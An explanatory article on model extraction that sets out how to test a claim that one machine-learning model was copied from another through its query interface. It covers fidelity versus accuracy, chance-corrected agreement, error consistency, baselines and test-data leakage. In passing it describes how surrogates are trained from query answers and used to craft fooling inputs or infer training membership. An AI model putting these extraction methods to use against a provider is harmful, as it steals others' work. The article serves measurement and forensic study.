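# Testing a claim of model theft: how to measure whether one AI model copies another

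## What it means to say a model was copied

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. The person making the copy never sees the inside of the original. They send it inputs, record its outputs, and train a second model to respond in the same way. The original is the *target* and the second model is the *copy*, also called a surrogate, a substitute or an extracted model. How good the copy is, and whether it counts as a copy at all, depends on what one compares. Two careful people can measure the same pair of models and reach opposite verdicts because "copy" has several conflicting meanings.

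### Models, parameters and interfaces

A model is a calculation that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) include in the model both its architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, and its parameters, which are the numbers set by training. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by one set of parameters (the weights), adds another set (the biases), and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. Training repeatedly adjusts these parameters to reduce the model's errors on example data. One of the paper's targets, an image classifier that its developers trained on a billion Instagram pictures, has 193 million parameters. Anyone who has the file containing them and knows the architecture can run the model.

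The provider usually keeps the model file on its own servers and sells customers access through a query interface (an API), typically charging per query. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs but hides the model's architecture and parameters.

Interfaces differ in how much they return. For a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, Jagielski and colleagues list five levels of detail:

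- the most likely label only
- that label with the model's confidence score
- the labels and scores of the few highest-scoring classes
- the scores of all classes
- the logits, which are the raw numbers from which the model computes its scores

A formula called softmax converts logits to scores. The score of class i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes j, where zᵢ is the logit for class i. If an image classifier computes logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", the scores are about 66%, 24% and 10%. If the interface returns only the label "cat", the customer cannot tell whether "dog" was a close second or far behind.

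Some interfaces also return explanations, such as a map of the regions of a picture that most influenced the result. A search engine or recommender returns a ranked list, often without scores. A language model takes text and returns text, and *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem for such systems in those terms. The level of detail in the output matters both to the person making the copy and to the person testing it. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and concluded that scores yield better copies than bare labels, and explanations yield better copies than scores.

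### Extraction, theft of the weights, and distillation

There is a more direct way to get hold of a model, which is to take the file. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) treats this as a separate offence, direct model theft, and keeps "extraction" for copying through queries. The two leave different things to test. A stolen file contains the target's own parameters, so if nobody has altered it since, comparing the numbers settles the matter. Extraction produces a fresh set of parameters, fitted to the target's answers, and the resemblance is a matter of degree. (There are routes in between. Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered a network's weights by monitoring the power consumption of the chip running it.)

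Distillation is harder to tell apart from extraction, because the training can be identical. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, usually to get a model that is smaller and cheaper to run. Often the developer owns both models and can look inside the teacher. But in some methods the student learns only from the teacher's finished outputs, and Oliynyk and colleagues point out that these methods work just as well for stealing a model. Distillation is authorised if the teacher's owner permits it, and comparing how the two models behave can't show whether the owner did.

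The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill now before Congress, draws the same line. It defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised querying to replicate, train or improve another model by getting round access controls, using fraudulent credentials or breaking the owner's terms of use. The volume, pattern and timing of the queries may serve as evidence of purpose. Training that complies with the owner's terms falls outside the definition, even if it produces a near-perfect copy. The bill does not set how closely the second model must resemble the first, so even a poor copy could count as an attack if it was made in breach of the terms.

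Existing law also treats the file and the answers differently. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, argues that a model's weights may qualify as a trade secret, whereas answers from a public interface are not secret. An official definition may come later. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, another bill would have the US standards institute develop one with industry. The NSA, CISA and FBI have already made accusations without one, naming six firms in September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). All of this concerns conduct, which is a separate question from the technical one of how close the copy came to the target.

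### Four goals, from strictest to loosest

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish four goals a person copying a model might have. In the table, f(x) is the target's output on an input x, g(x) is the copy's output, and y is the correct answer. "Label" means the class with the highest score.

| Goal | Formula | What a tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery | same architecture, and parameters of g = parameters of f | the parameters of both models |
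| Functional equivalence | g(x) = f(x) for every possible x | the outputs on all possible inputs, or a proof |
| Agreement on a chosen distribution D | Pr[ label of g(x) = label of f(x) ], with x drawn from D | both models' outputs on a sample from D |
| Task accuracy | Pr[ label of g(x) = y ], with (x, y) drawn from the task | the copy's outputs and the correct answers |

Exact recovery is impossible for someone who sees only a model's outputs, because many different parameter settings compute the same function. Functional equivalence is a weaker but still strict standard, which requires only that the two models behave identically on every input they could receive. A single input on which they differ is enough to refute equivalence, but even a million matching outputs do not prove it. Having both sets of weights may not settle the question either. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding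 whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Work on recovering parameters therefore tends to accept approximate copies. *Navigating the Deep* (2025), for example, accepts a copy whose output falls within a small relative error of the target's with high probability.

Functional equivalence requires two models to match on every possible input. Agreement, which the literature calls fidelity, measures how often they match on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution D. A tester can easily estimate it by drawing N inputs from D, counting those on which the two models give the same label, and dividing by N. The general definition replaces the label match with a similarity function S, so it can also cover scores, rankings or text. A functionally equivalent copy has 100% agreement on any distribution, but 100% agreement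 on D does not establish functional equivalence, because the copy can behave quite differently on other inputs.

The formula for task accuracy does not include the target model. In practice, the target's accuracy is the benchmark a copy has to reach, but a model can reach it even if its makers never queried the target. High task accuracy is therefore weak evidence about where a model came from.

### Matching the target's mistakes or correcting them

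Jagielski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drawing of red crosses, blue dots and three lines dividing them. The solid blue line is the target's decision boundary. The target assigns one class to each side and makes some mistakes. The green line follows a slightly different path but has the same points on each side, so it repeats every one of the target's decisions, including the wrong ones. The orange line separates the crosses from the dots perfectly. Jagielski and Papernot's account for general readers, *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (2020), counts two crosses and two dots that the blue and green lines misclassify and the orange line classifies correctly.

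A functionally equivalent copy would reproduce the blue line exactly. The green line agrees with the target at every point shown, and the orange line has full task accuracy. No line can do both, because the target is wrong at those four points, and a copy must either match it or give the correct answer.

A copy can score 100% on both agreement with its target and task accuracy only if the target is always right. Suppose the target is right on a share A of the inputs. On those inputs, a copy that agrees with the target is also correct, so each input can count toward both scores. On the remaining share, 1 − A, the copy can agree with the target or be correct, but not both. Its agreement and task accuracy therefore sum to at most 2A + (1 − A), or 1 + A. If the target is right 90% of the time, a copy that always agrees with it has a task accuracy of 90%, and a copy that is always correct has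 an agreement of 90%.

Which line is the better copy depends on the copy's purpose. Jagielski and Papernot describe two motives. A thief who wants to stop paying for the service, or to sell a competing one, would choose the orange line, because they need a model that does the job and have no use for the target's mistakes. Someone studying the target in order to attack it would choose the green line, because they want those mistakes. With a faithful copy on their own computer, they have full access to its parameters and can search for inputs that fool it, then try those inputs on the target. They can also use the copy to help work out whether a particular person's record was in the target's training data.

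The purpose of the copy also determines which inputs matter. A rival wants the copy to match the target on the inputs customers send, while someone preparing to fool the target wants it to match on ordinary inputs with small, deliberate changes. A copy may match the target well on customers' inputs but badly on the altered ones.

### Turning the accusation into a testable claim

The claim "the model was stolen" could mean that somebody took the file, that a rival's product is now as good as the target, or that the rival's product makes the same odd mistakes. No single experiment could disprove all three. The claim becomes testable once the claimant specifies the objects compared, the distribution of inputs, the measure of similarity, the threshold, the baselines and the query budget.

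A provider can change the model behind an interface without telling anyone, so whoever claims that a model was copied has to give the target's version or the date of the queries. They also have to specify which output the tester will look at.

The choice of inputs can greatly change the result. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of clothing images. With the measure and the training method held fixed, the copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of images altered to mislead the target, and 60.2% of inputs made of uniformly random values. The test should use *independent data*, meaning inputs that played no part in training the target or in building or selecting the copy. Otherwise, a copy may score well because it has memorised the answers.

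No single measure appears in all 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed. Some report task accuracy, some report agreement, and some report transferability, the share of inputs crafted to fool the copy that also fool the target. There is no standard way to measure transferability. Across twelve papers, the largest alteration allowed to an input ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, and since larger alterations generally fool models more easily, the scores are not comparable.

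A threshold makes sense only when compared with baselines. To copy the billion-picture classifier, Jagielski and colleagues trained a network on about 1.3 million public images, using the target's answers as labels. It reached 96.24% agreement with the target on a lenient measure that uses a model's five highest-scoring classes. A network of the same architecture, trained on the same images with their ordinary public labels and no access to the target, reached 95.11%. This second figure is the *floor*, the agreement that a comparable model reaches without any copying, and a threshold of 95% would have passed both networks. There is also a *ceiling*, because randomness in training or in the target's outputs can keep even an excellent copy below 100%. Task accuracy needs a reference point too, and Oliynyk and colleagues call it meaningful only when the paper also gives the target's accuracy.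 They found that only 18 of the 47 papers reported whether the copy started from scratch or from a model with earlier training, which would give it skill that didn't come from the target.

The last part is the query budget, the number of questions the copy-maker could put to the target. Among the papers in the review, it ranges from under 10,000 to over a million. A claim about budget should also state what other data the copy-maker had, because that data can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. On pictures of house numbers, Jagielski and colleagues got 94.71% agreement from 4,000 queries by ordinary training, and 96.38% from 250 queries by a method that also learned from the rest of the training images without their labels. The count should include any queries used to choose between candidate copies.

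### One copy, two verdicts

An invented example illustrates the six parts. A company's classifier sorts customer messages into three queues, for billing, delivery and returns. A rival sends it 5,000 messages and trains a copy on its labels. A tester then collects 1,000 new messages and has people decide the correct queue for each.

The target is right on 900 of the 1,000 messages, and the copy is right on 880 of those 900. On the 100 messages that the target gets wrong, the copy picks the correct queue 70 times, repeats the target's error 20 times, and makes a different error 10 times. The copy's task accuracy is therefore (880 + 70) / 1,000, or 95%, and its agreement with the target is (880 + 20) / 1,000, or 90%. The tester also trains a model of the same design on messages labelled by people, without using the target. That model has a task accuracy of 88% and agrees with the target on 86%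 of messages.

| Part of the claim | A commercial rival's version | The version of someone studying weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | the copy and the target as of a stated date, labels only | the same |
| Inputs | 1,000 new customer messages | the same |
| Measure | task accuracy | agreement |
| Threshold | at least the target's own 90% | at least 95% |
| Baseline without access | 88% | 86% |
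| Query budget | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Result | 95%, pass | 90%, fail |

Sampling error does not explain the failure, because with 1,000 messages the margin on a figure of 90% is about two percentage points either way. The copy is also less useful for studying the target's weaknesses than 90% suggests, since it matches the target on only 20 of the 100 messages the target gets wrong. The rival, however, has a better product than the one it queried and would probably call the exercise a success.

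The result also depends heavily on the 95% threshold in the right-hand column. If the claimant had required 88% agreement, the copy would have passed both tests while scoring only four points higher than the model without access. The claimant has to justify the threshold by the use they have in mind and commit to it before anyone runs the comparison.

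## Label agreement between classifiers

If a copy of a ten-class image classifier has "92% agreement" with its target, the two give the same label on 92 of every 100 test inputs. Two unrelated models will also agree on most inputs if both are good at the task, so this figure is not a score out of 100 for copying.

### How often unrelated models agree

If two ten-class models are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly across the nine wrong classes, they will agree on about 81% of inputs even if neither was built from the other. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of inputs. Both are wrong on 1%, and their labels match on a ninth of those, which adds about 0.1%.

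The accuracy of two models also limits how high or low their agreement can be. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, disagreement can't be smaller than the difference between the two models' error rates or larger than their sum. Two models with 90% accuracy must therefore agree on at least 80% of inputs. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three independent models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%. This difference follows from accuracy alone, so it isn't evidence that the middle model is the better copy.

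Agreement adds little information beyond task accuracy when the target is very accurate, because the two measures can differ only on inputs that the target gets wrong. Jagielski and colleagues copied a house-number classifier that was 97.36% accurate, so a copy's agreement could differ from its accuracy by at most 2.64 points. In all twelve results they report for house numbers and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, agreement exceeded accuracy by less than one point.

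### Correcting for chance

The usual correction for chance agreement is Cohen's kappa, which psychologists devised to compare human raters:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To get pₑ, the tester multiplies the shares of inputs that the two models assign to each class, then adds up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the models agree only as often as expected by chance.

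In the ten-class example, with equally common classes, each model assigns 10% of inputs to each class, so pₑ is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1, and kappa is (0.811 − 0.1) / 0.9, or 0.79. This is high for two unrelated models because kappa's baseline is the agreement expected from two models that ignore the input and guess each class as often as the real models do. Kappa therefore corrects for class frequencies but not for the fact that both models are usually right. The correction is still useful when one class dominates. If a target flags 5% of messages and a worthless copy flags none, they agree on 95% of messages, but kappa is 0.

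Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that does correct for accuracy, called error consistency. The tester first recodes every answer as right or wrong, then counts how often the two models are both right or both wrong. If the models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected share is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_obs is the observed share of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if they made errors independently. Two models that are each 90% accurate and make errors independently are both right on 0.81 of inputs and both wrong on 0.01. Both c_obs and c_exp are then 0.82, so error consistency is 0.

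The table compares that pair with two other invented pairs. Every model in it is 90% accurate.

| Pair | Both right | Same wrong class | Different wrong classes | Agreement | Kappa | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 81% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 81.1% | 0.79 | 0 |
| Some shared errors, all identical | 86% | 6% | 0% | 92% | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Errors on the same inputs, mostly different | 90% | 2% | 8% | 92% | 0.91 | 1.00 |

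The last two pairs have the same agreement and kappa but very different error consistency. The pair with perfect error consistency (1.00) gives the same wrong answer on only 2% of inputs, because error consistency depends on which inputs the models get wrong, not on which wrong class they choose. A test of whether a copy reproduces its target's mistakes therefore also needs to report how often the two models give the same wrong answer.

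*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that helps interpret the score. If a model repeats another's success or failure on some share of inputs, and is right or wrong independently on the rest with the same accuracy, the error consistency between the two models equals that share. A tester would therefore see a score of 0.56 if one model had "copied" 56% of the other's outcomes in this way.

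Models can reach high error consistency scores without any copying. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard image networks. The highest error consistency, 0.793, was between a 121-layer network and an 18-layer network from different design families. Both had trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, which may account for some of the resemblance.

Error consistency also becomes unreliable when the models make few errors or differ in accuracy. It is undefined if both models are perfect, and it is 0 if exactly one of them is, however accurate the other is. A difference in accuracy also lowers its maximum value. In the earlier example of customer messages, the target was 90% accurate and the copy 95%. They were both right on 880 messages and both wrong on 30, which gives an error consistency of (0.91 − 0.86) / 0.14, or 0.36. The highest possible value with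 those accuracies was 0.64.

Klein and colleagues recommend a confidence interval, which the tester can get by bootstrapping. The tester draws many new samples from the test inputs, each the same size as the original set and with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score for each. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval. In their simulations, the interval spanned about 0.2 even with 400 inputs. When they reanalysed published comparisons of vision models this way, many of the reported differences were not statistically significant.

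### The floor

The 81% figure depends on errors being independent, and in real networks they aren't. Some pictures are blurred or ambiguous, and most models get them wrong. Two models of this accuracy therefore usually agree on well over 81% of pictures, even when neither copied the other.

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture. Some pairs differed only in the random choices made during training, while others also used separate training data. The rate at which the two networks disagreed was close to the error rate of each. The error rate was typically 0.9 to 1.0 times the disagreement rate for pairs with separate data, and 1.0 to 1.3 times for pairs with the same data. For networks with 90% accuracy, these ranges imply agreement of about 89% to 90% with separate data and 90% to 92% with the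 same data.

Label agreement of 92% may occur without copying. A second network with the same design and training data as the target could reach it without anyone querying the target.

Jiang and colleagues also offer a partial explanation. Suppose a pool of many training runs is well calibrated, meaning that among inputs where 70% of the runs answer "cat", about 70% are cats. The answer of one more run is then distributed like the correct answer, so on average a network disagrees with that run as often as with the correct answer. They prove that the equality follows from calibration, but not that trained networks must be calibrated. On data unlike the training data, the equality held in many of their tests and failed in others.

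Since the floor depends on the task and the training data, a tester has to measure it by building a control model. There are several ways to do so:

- **Train on public labels.** Jagielski and colleagues did this for the billion-picture classifier. Over six comparisons with different architectures, amounts of data and training methods, the copies trained on the target's scores beat their controls by only 0.6 to 1.9 points on the lenient five-class measure.
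- **Train a matched pair.** Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained two students with identical architectures and settings. One learned from the teacher's logits and the other from the correct labels, so any difference between them comes from the teacher's outputs. They used the pairs to study accuracy, but the design works just as well for agreement.
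- **Copy a different model.** Stanton and colleagues distilled a second student by the same procedure from an independent teacher. If both students agree equally well with the original teacher, the agreement comes from general competence.

The floor can depend heavily on how much data the control gets. On CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes, Lanzillotta and colleagues' label-trained student was 35% accurate when it had a tenth as much data as the teacher, and the student that learned from the teacher was about 25 points better. With the full data, the advantage was only about 2 points. A control restricted to the copy's own small training set will therefore be weak, and the copy will look good by comparison. That comparison isolates the value of the target's answers. To find out how well an honest rival with a larger dataset would have done, a tester needs a second control trained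 on all the data such a rival could get.

### The ceiling

The ceiling comes partly from randomness in training, which starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in a random order. Small variations in a graphics chip's arithmetic add further differences. If two copies trained on the same answers from the target disagree about an input, at least one of them fails to match the target there, and which one fails depends on chance.

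In the clothing experiment mentioned earlier, Jagielski and colleagues tested how much this matters using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures in ten classes. They trained a target with one random seed for the starting parameters and another for the order of the examples. They then trained copies on the target's labels, giving them both of the target's seeds, one, or neither. They repeated each run ten times, producing 90 models.

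The agreement figures given earlier come from the last column, where neither seed matched. The altered images differ from the originals by up to 25/255 per pixel.

| Test inputs | Both seeds the same | Same order only | Same starting parameters only | Neither the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Altered images | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
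| Random values | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

With both seeds the same, only the chip's arithmetic still varied, yet agreement on ordinary images was only 93.7%. The seeds hardly matter on these images, since matching them raised agreement by 0.3 points, less than the sampling margin of about half a point either way for one pair of models on the 10,000 test images. Matching seeds raised agreement by 6.5 points on altered images and 5.5 points on random values, but only when both seeds matched.

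Jagielski and colleagues advise reading these figures against the models' accuracy of about 90%. This is useful for ordinary images, where 93.4% agreement is not far above what Jiang and colleagues' results would predict for networks that have merely trained on the same data. It does not help with random values, which have no correct class. Unrelated networks may favour the same one or two classes when shown noise, so a tester also has to measure this baseline agreement with a control, rather than assume it is 10%. The images on which copies fail to match tend to be unusual. By the best measures of typicality, nearly all 90 models classified the more typical half of the test images in the same way.

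The 93.4% ceiling applies to one training method on one dataset, not to copying in general. Stanton and colleagues trained a small target on 200 handwritten digits, so that it was about 85% accurate and made plenty of mistakes to copy. They then trained a second network of the same design on the target's full scores for up to nearly 700,000 images of handwriting, and agreement passed 99%.

The same approach did much worse with a larger network on CIFAR-100. Extra images raised agreement a little but left it far below 99%, although the copy had the same architecture as the target and so could in principle have matched it exactly. Stanton and colleagues identify the training process as a key reason for the gap, since the copy did not fully match the target even on the inputs it was trained on.

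### Targets that vary their answers

So far we have assumed that the target always gives the same answer to the same input. Some targets don't, which also lowers the maximum agreement a copy can reach. Suppose a target labels a picture "cat" on 80% of queries and "dog" on 20%. A copy that always answers "cat" has an 80% chance of matching the target's answer to a single query, and no copy can do better.

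Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, call the average of this maximum over a set of inputs the target's *output consistency*:

C = average over inputs x of max p_c(x)

where p_c(x) is the probability that one query returns class c, and the maximum is over classes. They estimated it by sending each input 25 times and calculating how often the most frequent label came back.

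The target models were spiking networks, in which artificial neurons communicate through pulses over time. They converted each pixel into random pulses over ten time steps, with brighter pixels more likely to produce a pulse, so the same picture could get different labels on different runs. The estimated ceilings were as follows.

| Dataset | Ordinary test images | Random values |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.7% | 63.6% |
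| Fashion-MNIST | 95.9% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.9% | 54.7% |

If agreement were not adjusted for these ceilings, spiking networks would appear much harder to copy than they are. One extraction method produced a copy of an ordinary digit classifier that agreed with it on 60.0% of random inputs, while the copy of the spiking classifier agreed on only 37.8%. Dividing the lower figure by its ceiling of 63.6% raises it to 59.5%, nearly the same as the ordinary classifier's. Across twelve combinations of method and dataset, this adjustment reduced the spiking networks' average shortfall on random inputs from 19.1 percentage points to 3.9.

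Noise does not fully explain these results. On ordinary digits, the copy of the spiking network reached 90.3% agreement, compared with 96.1% for the copy of the ordinary network, although the ceiling was 99.7%. Asking the target five times and keeping the most common label did not help. For three of the four methods, large differences on random inputs also remained on CIFAR-10 after the correction.

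The estimates have weaknesses too. Agreement on random inputs varied by up to 18 points between runs, and estimating the ceiling from 25 queries slightly overstates it when several classes are nearly tied. On the two greyscale datasets, the spiking target treated negative pixel values as zero, while the copy processed them unchanged.

When the target's answers are random, agreement on single answers can also rank a crude copy above an exact duplicate. Suppose the target answers "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20%. An exact duplicate will match it on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of queries, while a copy that always answers "cat" will match it on 80%. To recognise the duplicate, a tester has to repeat the queries and compare how often each model gives each answer.

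### Placing a copy between floor and ceiling

Once a tester has a floor and a ceiling, they can express a copy's agreement as a share of the range between them:

share of range = (agreement − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the copy with 92% agreement is a Fashion-MNIST classifier, a control without access to the target agrees with the target on 88% of test images, and the ceiling is 93.4%. The copy has covered (92 − 88) / (93.4 − 88), or about 74%, of the available range. This is more informative than 92% alone, but it is sensitive to small errors because the range is only 5.4 points wide.

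| What changes | Share of range |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% |
| A stronger control raises the floor to 91% | 42% |
| A better copying method raises the ceiling to 99% | 36% |
| The test has 10,000 images (sampling margin on the copy's figure only) | 64% to 84% |
| The test has 1,000 images (same margin) | 43% to 105% |

The floor and ceiling can also be equal. If a target has learned its training examples perfectly, its labels for them are the correct labels, so training a copy on those labels is the same as training a control on the correct answers. Both should reach the same agreement with the target, which leaves no range to measure, and any ratio would reflect noise.

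A high share does not prove that the copy picked up the target's peculiarities. A copy that is more accurate than the control will usually agree more often with an accurate target, whatever it has learned about the target's mistakes. Stanton and colleagues' control, a student of a different teacher, helps because it can gain accuracy from distillation too. The floor, the ceiling and the copy's agreement must also come from the same inputs. On the altered clothing images the ceiling was 67.1%, so a copy with 65% agreement there may be closer to its limit than one with 92% on ordinary images. A report should therefore give all three figures beside the share.

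### Comparing scores instead of labels

Label agreement counts each input as a match or a miss. If a target gives "cat" 51% and "dog" 49%, and a copy gives 49% and 51%, that input is a miss even though the scores are almost identical. Two models can also match on "cat" when one is nearly certain and the other is close to guessing. Measures that compare scores show how close the two models are in both cases.

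*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' scores. It runs from 0 for identical scores to 1 for scores with no overlap. *KL divergence* from the target's scores p to the copy's scores q is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all classes. It is also 0 for identical scores but has no upper limit. The table applies both measures to the earlier picture of a cat, using three invented copies and natural logarithms.

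| Model | Cat | Dog | Fox | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 66% | 24% | 10% | | |
| Copy A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Copy B | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Copy C | 66% | 33.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.38 |

All three copies agree with the target on the label. B is the worst copy by total variation, because its scores differ most overall. C is the worst by KL divergence, because it gives "fox" almost no chance while the target gives it 10%. If C's score for "fox" were exactly zero, perhaps because the interface rounds small numbers, the KL divergence would be infinite. KL divergence also changes if the target and copy are swapped, so a report has to state the direction. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure in the survey, avoids both problems by comparing each model's scores with the average of the two.

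The best measure depends on the use. Total variation is easier to explain, and one extreme score can't dominate it. KL divergence suits cases where a copy's false certainty would do harm. Someone who only needs the copy to make the same decisions can compare labels alone. Jagielski and colleagues note that confidence matters when trying to work out whether a particular record was in the target's training data, so that use would need a measure that compares scores.

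The interface determines which of these measures a tester can calculate.

| What the target returns | What the tester can calculate |
|---|---|
| Label only | agreement and kappa, plus error consistency if the correct answers are known |
| A few of the highest scores | the above, plus lower bounds on total variation and KL divergence, by merging the remaining classes into one |
| All scores | the above, plus exact total variation and KL divergence |
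| Logits | the above, plus differences between logits |
| Labels that vary from query to query | estimates of the score measures, from many repeated queries |

Comparing two models' logits requires care, because adding the same number to all of a model's logits leaves its scores unchanged. A copy-maker who saw only the target's labels had little information about its confidence, so a large KL divergence between the two models' scores would not be good evidence that the copy-maker's model is independent.

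Score measures need floors and ceilings, as label agreement does. They are also easier to manipulate. If someone halves all the logits of an exact copy of the cat classifier, its scores for the picture change from 66%, 24% and 10% to about 50%, 30% and 19%. The total variation rises from 0 to 0.16, yet the copy still gives the same label as the target on every input.

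## Test inputs, and the disagreements an average hides

Agreement, kappa and total variation are all averages over a set of test inputs, so the wrong inputs will make any of them misleading. Even with good inputs, a measured agreement of 95% has a sampling error, and most of the disagreements may fall on one kind of input or one group of people.

### How test data lose their independence

Test inputs are not independent if they overlap with the copy-maker's queries, the target's training data or the data used to choose between candidate copies. Each kind of overlap distorts the result differently.

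If the test includes some of the copy-maker's queries, the copy was already trained on the target's answers to them. Suppose a fifth of the test inputs are old queries, and the copy matches the target on 99% of those but on only 88% of new inputs. Its overall agreement is 90.2%, which overstates how often it matches the target on new inputs. Near-duplicates of old queries, such as a different crop of the same photograph, have a similar effect, and a search for identical files will miss them.

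Overlap between the test inputs and the target's training set is harder to notice. A target usually gets most of its training examples right, so an overlapping test contains few of its mistakes. Those mistakes are the best way to tell a copy from a competent model built independently.

Picking the best of several copies by test score inflates its measured agreement with the target, even if no model trained on the test inputs. Suppose a copy-maker builds 20 copies, each of which truly agrees with the target on 90% of inputs, and scores them all on the same 1,000 test inputs. If their scores vary independently, the best copy will score about 91.8% on average, purely by luck. Real copies of one target tend to fail on the same inputs, which shrinks this gain but doesn't eliminate it. Choosing the copy on one set of inputs and reporting its agreement on another avoids the problem.

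Queries used to copy an image classifier can easily overlap with the target's data, as a review by Oliynyk and colleagues shows. Copy-makers often use a large public collection of photographs as queries, and some of its classes may also appear in the target's task. Some researchers remove the shared classes or pictures, while others leave them in and report the size of the overlap. Oliynyk and colleagues advise checking the queries against both the target's training data and its test data, and advise against taking queries from a dataset's standard test set. If some test pictures are used as queries, the rest may still be independent, but scores on them are not strictly comparable with scores on the full set. This matters when two methods differ by a point or so.

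An outside tester often doesn't know what the target was trained on, and so cannot check whether the test inputs overlap with its training data. Inputs created after both models were released avoid this problem.

### Two error rates

Independent inputs can still come from very different places. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used two error rates to compare a target f with a copy g:

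R_test = (1/|D|) × the sum of d(f(x), g(x)) over all x in D

R_unif = (1/|U|) × the sum of d(f(x), g(x)) over all x in U

Here d is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they differ, so agreement is one minus the error rate. D is a test set that resembles the target's training data. U is a set of inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space, with each feature chosen independently from its permitted values. For a model that assesses loans, this might produce an applicant aged 19 with 40 years of employment. Tramèr and colleagues found that 10,000 such inputs gave stable estimates.

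They tried their methods on public decision trees from BigML, a company that hosts models. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input's features, such as whether income is above some value, until it reaches an end point, or leaf, which holds a label and a confidence score. One method changed a single feature at a time and watched for a different label or score, a sign of a split in the tree. It could miss a split if two leaves returned the same label and score. The results for four of the trees were as follows.

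| Tree | Leaves | Agreement on test data | Agreement on uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 26 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Email Importance | 109 | 99.13% | 99.90% |
| Steak Survey | 193 | 92.45% | 86.40% |
| Email Spam | 219 | 87.20% | 100.00% |

The copy of the spam filter matched its target on the uniform inputs but gave a different answer on about one in eight test emails. This is probably because many of the features count how often a particular word occurs, and most words are missing from most emails. Real emails therefore occupy a small corner of the input space, where uniform inputs almost never fall. The copy of the survey tree, by contrast, matched its target better on realistic inputs than on the space as a whole.

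The choice between the two rates can also change which copy looks better. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) tested copies of a small neural network trained on HELOC, a dataset on home-equity credit. The copy-maker received *counterfactuals*, versions of an input altered so that the target's decision changes. With 100 queries, a copy made using counterfactuals from a method called ROAR agreed with the target on 91% of test data and 87% of uniform inputs, while one made using another method, C-CHVAE, agreed on 77% and 90%. With 200 queries, the C-CHVAE copy's agreement rose by one percentage point on test data and fell by five on uniform inputs.

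If the test data resemble what users send, agreement on them is evidence of how the copy will behave in use. Agreement on uniform inputs is evidence of how much of the input space the copy reproduces, which has little practical meaning for photographs or text because nearly all of that space is noise. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of landing in the region that matters to models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 uniform inputs has about one chance in a thousand of including any relevant picture.

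### Branches that test data miss

Uniform inputs are more useful for decision trees, which often take a few dozen features with known ranges. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 attacks that exploit a model's explanations of its decisions. They point out that a copy can agree closely with a tree on natural test data but lack whole branches that no test input reaches. They therefore prefer uniform sampling for testing claims to have recovered the tree's full function.

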